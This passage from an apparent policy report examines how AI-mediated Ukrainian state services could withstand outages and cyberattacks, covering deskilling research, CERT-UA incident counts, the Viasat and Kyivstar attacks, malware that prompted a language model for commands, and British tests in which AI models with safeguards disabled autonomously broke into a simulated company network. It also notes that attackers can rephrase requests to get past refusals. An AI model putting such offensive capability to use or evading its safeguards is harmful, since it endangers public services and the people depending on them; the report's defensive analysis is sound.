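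Faults and storms can cause common failures too, but an intelligent attacker looks for them. The fallback's 95% figure is an average over the year, and an attacker can wait for the other 5%, perhaps a night when a missile strike has already cut the power. An attacker can also use one stolen administrator password on both systems, or take down the portal and then flood the telephone line that people turn to. Ross and colleagues describe attackers who combine cyber, physical and deceptive methods, adapt to the defence and exploit other strains on a system. They warn that an attacker may use the confusion of a recovery to break in again.

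Past reliability is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will withstand an attack. If a disk fails once in a thousand days, an engineer can reasonably expect similar disks to do the same, but a register that nobody has broken into for a thousand days may simply not have interested a capable attacker yet. Once an attacker finds a way in, he can use it repeatedly. Past reliability is also weak evidence that cloud sites can back each other up in an attack if they lie within range of the same missiles.

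The calculation is still useful as a best case. If a service misses its target even when every failure is independent, an attacker will only make it worse. Engineers can then check each layer for any single thing whose loss or compromise would disable both channels, such as a building, a supplier, a password or a person.

### When people have to take over

Every fallback eventually relies on people, and automation changes what those people can do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the operators of industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers often automated the easy parts of a job because they thought people were unreliable, then left the operator with the hardest parts, which they couldn't work out how to automate.

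The operator also lost practice. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again by the time he needs to take over. This usually happens when something has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in.

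Monitoring the machine is no easier, because even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. Officials who review recommendations from ePermit, the licensing system, may face a similar problem if nearly all the recommendations are right.

Parts of this apply directly to Ukraine. Diia's support desk already passes only complex cases to staff, so new employees may see few of the simple cases that people usually learn on. If the automated system failed, they would also have to handle large numbers of simple cases quickly. But a clerk usually has more time than a pilot and can look up a rule, ask a colleague or tell an applicant to come back tomorrow. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they had time, so the danger is greatest when a long queue forces clerks to rush.

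Recent experiments give her argument some support. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, some with an AI assistant, which was then taken away. In the larger and better-controlled of their two fraction experiments (585 participants), the AI group solved 71% of the final problems alone, compared with 77% in the control group. Those who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap between answer-seekers and hint-seekers may partly reflect existing differences between them.

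People may also perform worse without AI than managers expect from watching them work with it. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had requested AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so the AI may not account for the whole gap. But the AI users' earlier scores overstated how well they would do without it. A ministry that wants to know whether its clerks could manage without AI should test them without it.

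These experiments last minutes and mostly show people failing to learn, rather than experts losing a skill they already had. The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, where AI helps doctors spot growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. After their clinics introduced AI, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly.

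A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their results hadn't improved while they used the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The trial had too few doctors to rule out a modest loss.

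The closest comparison comes from office work, and it is more encouraging. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies. During AI outages, agents who had used it for some time still finished chats faster than they had before it was introduced, particularly if they had tended to follow its suggestions, so they seem to have learned from it. However, the outages were short and rare, and the researchers could measure only how long chats took during them, not whether agents solved the problem.

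These agents stayed in every conversation and saw how customers reacted. Diia.AI deals with citizens without a clerk present, so clerks learn nothing from the exchange. An experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), is closer to this arrangement. An AI agent took over some of the chats that suited it and left the rest to staff. Customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on the chats the AI could take and rose by 0.09 points on those that only people handled. Being left with the harder cases didn't make the staff's service worse, at least at first. The results don't show how well the staff would have coped if the AI had stopped.

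The studies suggest that people who take part in the work can keep or even improve their skills, while people who only collect answers learn less. Nobody has yet shown that AI makes experienced clerks worse at their jobs. The more likely problem for Ukraine is that clerks hired after the AI assistants arrived will never learn to do the work without them.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She also wanted training to teach general strategies, since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. Service centres could similarly have each clerk handle a few ordinary cases a week without AI, and occasionally one without the register. Changing the software may help less. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback on how people used an AI assistant made them rely on it less for answers,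 but getting them to perform better alone than people who had never had AI remained a challenge.

People who haven't practised working without AI may put work off when it stops. Oh and colleagues asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days. Some postponed tasks until the study ended or dropped them. We can't conclude from ten volunteers, several of them students, what civil servants would do, but a clerk who expects the system back by the afternoon may well tell applicants to wait.

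### Losing functions in order

Graceful degradation means giving up functions in a planned order so that the most important ones last longest. An AI-mediated state service could do this in four steps.

| Step | What citizens can still do | When to use it | What the ministry needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | Ask in their own words, receive documents and start procedures | All layers work and the logs look normal | Checks on permissions outside the model |
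| Answers only | Ask about rules and procedures | Someone may be manipulating the model or its link to services | A switch that disconnects the model from every service |
| Fixed forms | Pick a service from a menu and fill in a form | The model or gateway fails, or its answers prove unreliable | Forms that staff maintain and test |
| Staff with offline records | Apply in person and get some documents from a saved copy | The portal, network or register is down | Recent copies, paper forms and clerks who have practised |

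Operators won't always move through these steps in order. If the model failed, Diia would skip the answers-only step. If the register failed, operators could still collect applications through forms and process them later, provided they told people about the delay.

Bainbridge objected to this kind of degradation because gradual decline can hide a machine's failure until an operator can no longer correct it. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A language model makes this problem worse because its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. The service should therefore change in distinct steps and announce each one, for example with a banner saying that the assistant can currently give advice but can't issue documents, rather than let the assistant carry on with whatever data it can still reach.

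The last step needs the most preparation. A copy of a register made on Monday won't show that someone sold a flat on Tuesday. Clerks can still use it to issue a dated certificate of what the register contained on Monday, which may be enough for a landlord or a school. They can't safely use it to process another sale, because a dishonest owner could sell the same flat twice before the register was restored. Clerks can record births and deaths on paper, with the time, and enter them later. Each law that governs a register would have to say which of these things clerks may do.

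Offline copies also create a risk of theft. If every service centre held the whole property register, a thief could steal all of it by breaking into one centre. The ministry could limit the damage by encrypting the copies, giving each centre only its own district's records, and leaving out data for services that can wait.

An attacker may deliberately force a service to fall back to manual work, because it is easier to fool a busy clerk with a forged passport than to get past the app's identity check. Clerks who work offline should therefore issue only documents that the state can cancel later, and keep a list of them for checking. After an outage, staff should compare the restored register with the paper records before they reconnect the agent, even if they are under pressure to restore it quickly.

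### How far theory can go

Some of these conclusions follow from logic and hold in any country. For example, a service that needs five layers can't be more available than the least available one. A ministry can check its own plans against this without waiting for an outage.

Shared downtime can't be estimated from theory alone. Whether it is 5% or 50% depends on cables, contracts and passwords that only the operators can examine, and on choices the attacker hasn't made yet. Theory is also not enough to decide how many days without pension applications would justify the cost of another data centre, because that is a political decision.

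The broader claims about organisations are harder to test. Woods writes that the key evidence for graceful extensibility comes from case studies of organisations that coped and organisations that collapsed. These studies are good for showing how people adapt, but researchers usually know the outcome before they begin, so they may see initiative in the organisations that coped and rigidity in those that collapsed. A fairer test would rate several Ukrainian agencies on Hollnagel's four abilities now, and later compare how much service each lost in attacks of similar severity.

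Exercises could provide evidence sooner. The digital ministry could disconnect the model for a morning, then on another day have a few service centres work without the register, and measure how many people still received the service they came for. The ministry would also learn how long clerks take to switch, whether the forms still work and which dependencies nobody had listed. An exercise would still be a less severe test than an attack, because the ministry would choose the day and could stop at any time.

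## Counts of cyberattacks and tests of AI hacking ability

CERT-UA, Ukraine's national cyber incident response team, publishes official counts of real attacks every six months. It belongs to the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection, the agency that protects government networks. Most of the attacks it counts took skilled people to carry out, but recent tests of AI models suggest that attackers may soon need much less skill and money.

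### The official figures

The first three columns below come from the half-yearly reports of the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection of Ukraine, *Russian Cyber Operations* and its successor, *Cyber Threats*. The last column comes from Компьютерное Обозрение's *На 10% зросла кількість опрацьованих CERT-UA кіберінцидентів в першому півріччі* (2026), which gives only a total.

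| Severity | Second half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 1 | 0 | Not given |
| High | 10 | 6 | 5 | Not given |
| Medium | 2,454 | 2,944 | 2,895 | Not given |
| Low | 110 | 67 | 9 | Not given |
| Total | 2,575 | 3,018 | 2,909 | 3,309 |

dev.ua's *In 2025, the number of hostile cyberattacks increased by 37%* reports 4,315 incidents in 2024 and 5,927 in 2025. Subtracting the second-half count from the 2024 total leaves 1,740 incidents for the first half of that year, so the half-yearly count nearly doubled in two years. In the part of that period with severity figures, critical and high-severity incidents fell from 11 to 7 to 5.

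CERT-UA noted that the second half of 2025 was the first half-year since the invasion with fewer incidents than the previous one, and suggested that Ukrainian organisations might be adapting. But the drop was only 4%, and the next half-year's total was 14% higher. The fall in serious incidents is better evidence for CERT-UA's view, but the numbers are so small that two bad weeks could reverse the fall.

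*War in Ukraine's cyberspace* (2026), by Estonia's state information security authority (RIA), calls 2025 the first year of the full-scale war without a cyberattack that had a major impact on society. But it too warns against drawing far-reaching conclusions from one good year, since serious attacks usually take long and well-hidden preparation. An intruder who spent 2025 preparing an attack wouldn't appear in that year's count unless someone noticed.

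### What counts as an incident

Most of what security staff look at never becomes an incident. The State Cyber Protection Centre, which watches government networks for the same agency, uses sensors on networks and monitoring software on computers to record events, such as a login from an unusual place. Software turns suspicious events into alerts, and analysts decide which alerts are incidents. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Державний центр кіберзахисту в першому півріччі опрацював 248 кіберінцидентів* (2026), the centre processed 141.5 million events in the first half of 2026, which produced about 9,500 alerts and 248 incidents.

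A year earlier, the centre had recorded 535 incidents, according to the State Cyber Protection Centre's *Vulnerability Detection and Cyber Incident/Cyber Attack Response System* (2025). Its count more than halved while the national total rose by almost 10%, even though the number of computers it monitored roughly doubled, from 40,000 to 81,000. Perhaps its protection improved and attackers moved to organisations it doesn't cover. The centre may also have changed what it records. It has used the term "security events" inconsistently, reporting "millions" for the first half of 2025 but about 17,300 for the whole year in its annual summary.

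The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) says it has neutralised more than 16,000 "cyberattacks and critical cyber incidents" since February 2022. CERT-UA recorded one critical incident in 2025, so the two agencies can't be counting the same things. One of the SSU's examples is a three-hour attempt to overload a television channel's website with up to 200,000 requests a minute. An agency could count that as one attack or as up to 36 million hostile requests.

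Microsoft ranks Ukraine third in the world for cyberattacks, behind the United States and Israel (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is third in world for cyberattacks after US and Israel*). The ranking presumably depends on where Microsoft's customers are, so it is a poor check on the official totals.

Government rules from 2023 grade an incident's severity by how far it threatens the working of a system and the country's security. The grades barely distinguish most cases, since 99.5% of incidents in the second half of 2025 were medium. Low-severity incidents fell from 110 to 9 in a year. Attackers are unlikely to have almost stopped making minor attacks, so staff probably began grading or recording them differently.

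The critical incident of late 2024 was probably the December attack that took the Justice Ministry's registers offline. It would have affected anyone trying to sell a flat that month far more than the other 2,574 incidents combined. The critical incident of early 2025 was probably the attack on the railway, which CERT-UA describes as the largest of that half-year. Hours of service lost and the number of users affected would be much more informative to people who depend on state services than the total number of incidents. CERT-UA could publish both figures for its critical and high incidents without much work, since there were only 12 in 2025.

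The count also leaves out many attacks on the military. CERT-UA recorded fewer attacks on the security and defence sector in late 2025, but warned that the drop didn't reflect reality because military cyber units handle many of those cases themselves. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Over 80% of Russian cyberattacks in H1 2025* (2025), the head of the agency says that 82% of incidents targeted civilian infrastructure, but the true share is probably lower because those military cases are missing.

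Better detection raises the total as well. CERT-UA says its ability to see infections keeps improving and attacks are becoming more intense, but it doesn't estimate how much each contributes to the increase. A town hall that gets its first monitoring software may report ten incidents instead of none and still be safer than before.

### Town halls, repeat visits and phone calls

Local authorities were still the most frequent target in early 2026, after their share of incidents rose from 32% in late 2024 to 34% and then 38% by the end of 2025. Local councils run most of the service centres, so an attack on a council could close its counter. If the attacker also took down Diia, residents would lose access to services both in person and online.

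In July 2025, CERT-UA began seeing a group encrypt local governments' computers with ransomware, which makes files unreadable until the victim pays. The attackers first deleted the recovery copies that Windows keeps on the same machine. A local government with copies stored elsewhere could still have restored its files.

Ukraine also has more than 1,400 municipalities, many with small councils, while the State Cyber Protection Centre's monitoring covered 39 local authorities in mid-2025. We therefore can't tell from the official share whether Russia particularly wants to break into councils or just finds them easy targets.

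CERT-UA also saw attackers return to systems they had already breached. Some seemed to be checking whether an old password still worked or the original flaw was still unfixed. These attempts sometimes succeeded because the victim had restored the service without removing the cause of the breach. After one attack on critical infrastructure, staff reset the passwords, kept watching the logs, and saw repeated login attempts on the old accounts from hijacked network devices inside Ukraine.

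In early 2025, many attackers stole what they could and left quickly. By the end of the year, more of them were trying to keep their access for later. A ministry under pressure to reopen a register should therefore treat restoring the service and removing the intruder as separate jobs, and should not declare the incident over until it has removed the intruder.

Attackers have also become better at fooling people. As Ukrainians grew wary of suspicious emails, two groups started making audio and video calls to members of the defence forces and staff of state bodies. The callers used Ukrainian mobile numbers, spoke fluent Ukrainian and knew details about the person or organisation. They sent the malicious file only after the conversation. Bad grammar used to give many of these attacks away, but staff can't rely on it to detect fluent callers. They would do better to hang up and ring back on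 a number from the official directory.

The latest figures suggest that deception is still common. Internetua's *Кібератаки хакерів на українців зосередилися на чотирьох напрямках* (2026) gives the agency's breakdown for the first half of 2026: 33% of incidents involved spreading malicious software, 31% social engineering (tricking people), 15% actual infections and 4.5% compromised systems. Some attackers used fake government pages, including imitations of CERT-UA's site. Infections made up 21% of incidents a year earlier, so attackers may be failing more often, although people may also be reporting more failed attempts.

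### AI in real attacks

CERT-UA reported in 2025 that hackers had moved from using AI to write deceptive emails to using it to write malicious code. Its main example was Wrecksteel, a file-stealing program also described in The Record's *Russian hackers turn to AI as old tactics fail, Ukrainian CERT says*. Researchers believed, based on the style of the code, that AI had written some of Wrecksteel's scripts, but a careful human programmer can write in the same style.

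A stronger case came in July 2025, when CERT-UA described LameHug, a malicious program sent to Ukrainian government bodies. The evidence of AI use was in the program itself, which, while running, prompted a language model to write its next commands. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group within Russian military intelligence. LameHug relied on a public service to host the model, and that service could cut it off. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers avoids this problem.

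Neither case shows that AI made the attacks more successful. Компьютерное Обозрение reports that attackers increasingly used AI in the first half of 2026 to make their campaigns larger and more convincing, but does not give the number of AI-assisted incidents. Counting them would be difficult, because a reader can't tell from a well-written email whether a person or an AI wrote it.

More recent evidence comes from Britain, where the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had expected AI to help attackers. In September 2026, companies were fixing software flaws at a record rate, but attacks had still not risen to match, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In early November, the NCSC's head warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months, but experts still hadn't seen a corresponding increase in attackers exploiting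 those software flaws, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers using AI agents built for legitimate security testing, often with cheap open models. The earlier statements could still be right, because victims report incidents late and attackers who switch to AI can increase the number of AI-assisted attacks without increasing the total.

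The NCSC found that these agents exploited no new weaknesses. This is only partly reassuring for Ukraine, which still has many old ones. In the first half of 2026, the State Cyber Protection Centre scanned 85 organisations and found 1,746 vulnerabilities, 44% of them in outdated or vulnerable components. The organisations had fixed about a quarter of the vulnerabilities. A human attacker might never try the rest, but an AI agent can keep trying them all night at little cost. This fits the NCSC's forecast in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will probably make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

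### The British hacking tests

Laboratory tests measure what the best models can do under known conditions. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

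AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company network whose security design experts had reviewed. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the builders didn't deliberately leave a way in, so a model had to find one they hadn't planned. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

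GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

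Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests. No security team was watching the network or trying to remove the intruder. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

How much these conditions matter depends on the target. The safeguards are a real obstacle to anyone using the public version. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get round them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still doesn't refuse about one in twelve, and a patient attacker can rephrase his request, though OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky. The safeguards wouldn't restrain an intelligence service that had stolen a model's files or was using an open-weight model of similar ability.

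The missing defenders matter a great deal for a ministry with staff on watch around the clock, but less for a small council whose only computer technician works during the day. Extra starting access is also not unusual in Ukraine, where attackers return with passwords from earlier break-ins. A council that hasn't properly cleaned its systems after a break-in may give an attacker a similar head start.

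Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about Zero Energy, but that is only one network. The models might do much worse on a state register built from 20-year-old software that few people understand, or much better if nobody has updated that software. The security company Irregular found more mixed results. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category.

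The low price may matter more than the perfect score. At $168 per attempt, targeting every Ukrainian municipality once would cost about $250,000. Real attempts would cost more and many would fail, but Russia could afford them. Most councils have so far been partly protected because they were too unimportant to justify a skilled hacker's time, and cheap AI attacks would remove that protection.

The NCSC responded to the results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh argues that AI's progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. That is sensible advice even if the test overstates what attackers can do today, because replacing old systems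 takes years and the models improved this much in eight months.

### Whether cyberattacks matter in war

Scholars disagree about how much cyberattacks achieve in a war. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control, which limits what their attacks can achieve. A powerful attack usually takes a long time to prepare, because the hackers must learn how the target works without being noticed. If they hurry, the attack is likely to do little or to get out of control. He studied five major disruptive operations carried out against Ukraine before the full-scale invasion and found that this trade-off had limited the strategic value of all five. NotPetya, a destructive program released in Ukraine in 2017, did enormous damage but spread around the world and hit Russian companies too.

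Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov reached a similar conclusion in *Invisible Digital Front* (2019) by comparing the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. They found little sign that either side's cyberattacks affected the fighting. Their data came from public reports, so they would have missed secret operations, which may be the most useful ones.

Jon Bateman wrote *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022) for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He concluded that disruptive cyberattacks may have helped Russia modestly at the start of the full-scale invasion but did negligible damage afterwards compared with its missiles and artillery. Russia couldn't keep attacking at the pace of the first weeks. He thought spying was probably the main purpose of Russia's hacking, but that it had brought little military benefit either.

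David Cattler and Daniel Black, who both worked for NATO, had argued the opposite in *The Myth of the Missing Cyberwar* (2022). They described a coordinated campaign against Ukrainian government and military networks around the invasion, and thought observers underrated it because they expected something more spectacular. Other critics of the sceptics add that Ukraine's defenders stopped many attacks with a lot of foreign help. If so, the effects were small because the defence was good, and a less prepared country shouldn't count on the same result.

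CERT-UA's reports give some support to both sides. CERT-UA found that Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, carried out some cyberattacks during or shortly before missile strikes in the same region, which made it harder for defenders to respond. But it says this happened only sometimes, and that defenders probably stopped most of the unit's destructive attacks in early 2025. It infers the latter partly because Sandworm's attacks rarely appeared on the Telegram channels that used to publicize them, but that could also be because Sandworm decided to keep quiet.

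Cheap AI hacking weakens Bateman's point about pace more than the sceptics' other arguments, because a state that runs out of skilled hackers can run more copies of a model. It may also ease Maschmeyer's trade-off, since the models AISI tested learned their way around an unfamiliar network in hours. But AISI didn't test whether they could stay hidden from defenders for months, or limit the damage to the intended target. Russia's army would also still have to be ready to exploit an outage when it happened.

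Cyberattacks matter to state services even if the sceptics are right about the war, because an attack that doesn't move the front line can still stop people selling homes or proving that they are married. If AI does loosen Maschmeyer's trade-off, CERT-UA's count of critical and high-severity incidents should rise, not just its total. That count hadn't risen by the end of 2025, but the models that beat Zero Energy came later.

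## Two attacks on communications: Viasat and Kyivstar

An attack on a communications company can cut people off from state services even if no state computer is attacked. Russian hackers attacked the satellite company Viasat in February 2022 and the mobile operator Kyivstar in December 2023. In a count like CERT-UA's, each attack would be one incident among thousands.

### The satellite modems

Viasat's KA-SAT network connected 110,000 to 120,000 modems at the time of the attack, according to *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*, a CyberScoop report on a 2023 conference talk by Mark Colaluca, Viasat's head of information security. Skylogic, a subsidiary of the French satellite operator Eutelsat, ran the ground equipment for Viasat. Administrators reached this equipment through a VPN, which lets authorised staff connect to a private network over the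 internet.

On the evening of 23 February, an intruder failed several times to log in to the VPN, then found a working credential hours later. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* describes how the intruder then moved through the network of a management centre in Turin, first to servers that showed how many modems were online and then to one that delivered software to the modems.

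At 03:02 UTC on 24 February, about ten minutes after Vladimir Putin announced the invasion, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that when staff forced these modems offline, others took their place. At about 04:15, modems across Europe started to disconnect, and within 45 minutes tens of thousands were offline. The intruder had sent them management commands that overwrote data in their memory. The security company SentinelOne later identified the data-wiping malware and named it AcidRain.

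The flood also kept disconnected modems from rejoining the network, because Viasat's servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes. When engineers blocked the flood, the attackers began sending forged messages that made the network disconnect particular modems, and they changed the messages as the engineers adapted.

*Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT Incident & Implications for Distributed Communication Environments* (Slowik, 2024) concludes that at least two teams were at work, perhaps under the same command, because these tactics differed so much from those of the wiper attack. The wiper team came in through the management network and struck once, while the flood team used customers' equipment and kept going for weeks. Slowik thinks Russia's Sandworm unit was responsible for the wiper, but finds too little evidence to say who ran the flood. It is still unclear how the attackers took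 over the customers' equipment.

The wiper disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems, more than a third of the network. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The attack hit most of the modems that had been active in Ukraine.

It also cut remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. The turbines were in central Europe, according to Enercon's statement in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*, though many accounts place them all in Germany. They switched to automatic operation and kept generating electricity. Colaluca said Viasat hadn't known that a large wind farm depended on its service. Many wind farms had no backup link, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack*, though some restored contact over mobile networks. Enercon took until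 19 April, nearly eight weeks, to reconnect 95% of the turbines.

### Why Viasat sent out new modems

Viasat said a factory reset would fully restore the modems, but by the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The wiper had erased data that a modem needs to join the network, so damaged modems couldn't download a repair and someone had to handle each one. This was slower because Viasat sold its service through distributors and usually didn't deal with users directly. Posting a working modem was easier than collecting a broken one, resetting it and sending it back.

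Thousands of customers were still offline in May, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by NATO CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia. Thousands of the modems never worked again. A state with equipment in hundreds of service centres could face the same problem, and would recover faster if each region kept some spare routers already set up.

Viasat's explanation of the attack also changed. In March 2022 it blamed a misconfigured VPN and said it had no evidence that the attackers had used its normal process for updating modems. In 2023 Colaluca said the attackers had delivered the wiper through a server used for updates, and that Viasat still didn't know how they got into the VPN. He ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown software flaw, and said the company had considered whether an insider was involved. A ministry that relied on the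 2022 explanation might have checked its VPN settings and ignored its update server.

### The effect on Ukraine's army

According to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022), the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said the attack was meant "to disrupt Ukrainian command and control during the invasion". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that some affected users were in the Ukrainian military. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, deputy head of the State Service of Special Communications, told journalists there had been "a really huge loss in communications", and many assumed he meant the army's.

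He later rejected that interpretation in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*. He said the army had lost a backup, while the land lines it mainly used kept working. Critics said he was contradicting himself, and that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would need satellites once Russia jammed their radios. But a person who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zero Day that it had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to have a huge effect.

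Zhora had good reason to play down the damage during a war. But EuRepoC's *Major Cyber Incident*, an analysis by a European group that tracks cyberattacks, also describes the effect on the military campaign as limited. Some units probably lost a link they needed, but the army as a whole could still coordinate. The effect might have been much worse if missiles had cut the land lines that morning.

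### Seven months inside Kyivstar

On the morning of 12 December 2023, about 24 million Kyivstar subscribers lost mobile service. Illia Vitiuk, then head of the SSU's cyber department, gave the main account of the attack in a Reuters interview carried by Insurance Journal (2024). He said the hackers had probably tried to break in by March, had been inside since at least May, and had probably had full access since November. They then wiped "almost everything", including thousands of virtual servers and PCs. A virtual server is a computer that exists as software on a physical machine, so someone with administrator rights can delete many quickly.

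Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, said in The Record's *CEO of Ukraine's largest telecom operator describes Russian cyberattack* that the hackers had probably taken over one employee's account and used it to reach others, until they controlled Active Directory, the central system that manages accounts and access. Vitiuk thought an insider was unlikely, because an insider could have helped the hackers move much faster.

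Komarov said the hackers had also planned to damage physical equipment, including nearly 100,000 base station units, which connect phones to the network. Technicians would have had to repair these by hand, which could have taken months. He thought the plan failed because staff quickly disconnected equipment, the two parts of the attack interfered with each other, and the hackers hadn't allowed for Kyivstar using equipment from so many manufacturers. Mixed equipment costs more to maintain, but it may have helped prevent this damage.

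Kyivstar itself caused part of the outage. In AAP's *Largest cyberattack of war hits Ukraine phone operator*, Komarov says the company couldn't stop the attack by other means, so it physically shut down its network to limit the hackers' access. If the base stations were really in danger, losing service for a few days was much better than losing it for months. Staff at a state register may have to decide just as quickly whether to shut it down.

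Kyivstar and the SSU publicly disagreed about the damage. On 13 December Kyivstar dismissed as "fake" the "rumors" that the attack had destroyed its computers and servers, although Komarov had already said the attack had partially destroyed the company's IT infrastructure. In January Kyivstar wouldn't confirm how long the hackers had been inside, according to CyberScoop's *Russian hackers reportedly breached telecom network months before attack*. The company also said it had seen no evidence of a leak of personal data. Vitiuk said the hackers' level of access would have let them steal personal information, locate phones and intercept text messages. He didn't say they had done so, but the possibility matters for any service that sends login codes by text.

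### Sirens, card payments and street lights

The Kyivstar outage also disrupted air raid alerts. Ukrinform's *Air raid alert system disabled after cyberattack on Kyivstar telecom operator* reports that alerts stopped working in Bucha, Irpin and several other places in the Kyiv region. The system also had scattered faults in the city of Boryspil and 75 more settlements, where the regional administration said another system was sending the same signal. Police and rescue workers were to announce raids through loudspeakers where there were problems.

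Some cash machines and card terminals at Oschadbank, a state-owned bank, stopped working. PrivatBank warned that its own might be unreliable. In Lviv, workers had to switch on the street lights by hand, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's top mobile and bank companies suffer hacker attack*. A separate attack caused some of that day's banking trouble by flooding the online bank Monobank with traffic for about 40 minutes.

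Terminals and street light controllers can contain SIM cards, and their owners may never have considered what happens when the mobile operator fails. The case of Viasat and the wind farm involved a similar oversight. The power company DTEK lost one of its Kyiv customer service numbers because it was a Kyivstar number. State hotlines could avoid this cheaply by publishing numbers on at least two networks.

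The interior minister, Ihor Klymenko, said emergency numbers still worked and people could call relatives or emergency services from the nearest police or fire station. Interfax-Ukraine's *Sandworm hacker group behind cyber attack on Kyivstar* reports Vitiuk as saying that the attack had a significant effect on civilians but not on military communications, because the armed forces used different protocols. However, Vitiuk would probably not have announced a serious military failure during the war.

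### Why national roaming failed

Ukraine already had a fallback for the loss of a mobile operator. On 7 March 2022, Kyivstar, Vodafone and Lifecell started free national roaming, which lets one company's customers use another's network. It began with calls and texts, according to TeleGeography's *Ukrainian Telcos*. Roaming is useful in wartime because a missile may destroy one company's mast but leave another's nearby standing.

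On the morning of the Kyivstar attack, Diia told people to use national roaming. Institute of Mass Information's *"Kyivstar" suffers a large-scale outage* (2023) reproduces its instructions for turning off automatic network selection and choosing Vodafone or Lifecell. By early afternoon, a digital ministry official was saying that roaming didn't work because Kyivstar's network couldn't pass subscriber information to the other companies, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kyivstar fallout* (2023). A network normally has to check a roaming customer's identity and permitted services with her own operator. Vodafone's masts were working, but Kyivstar had no working system to respond to these checks.

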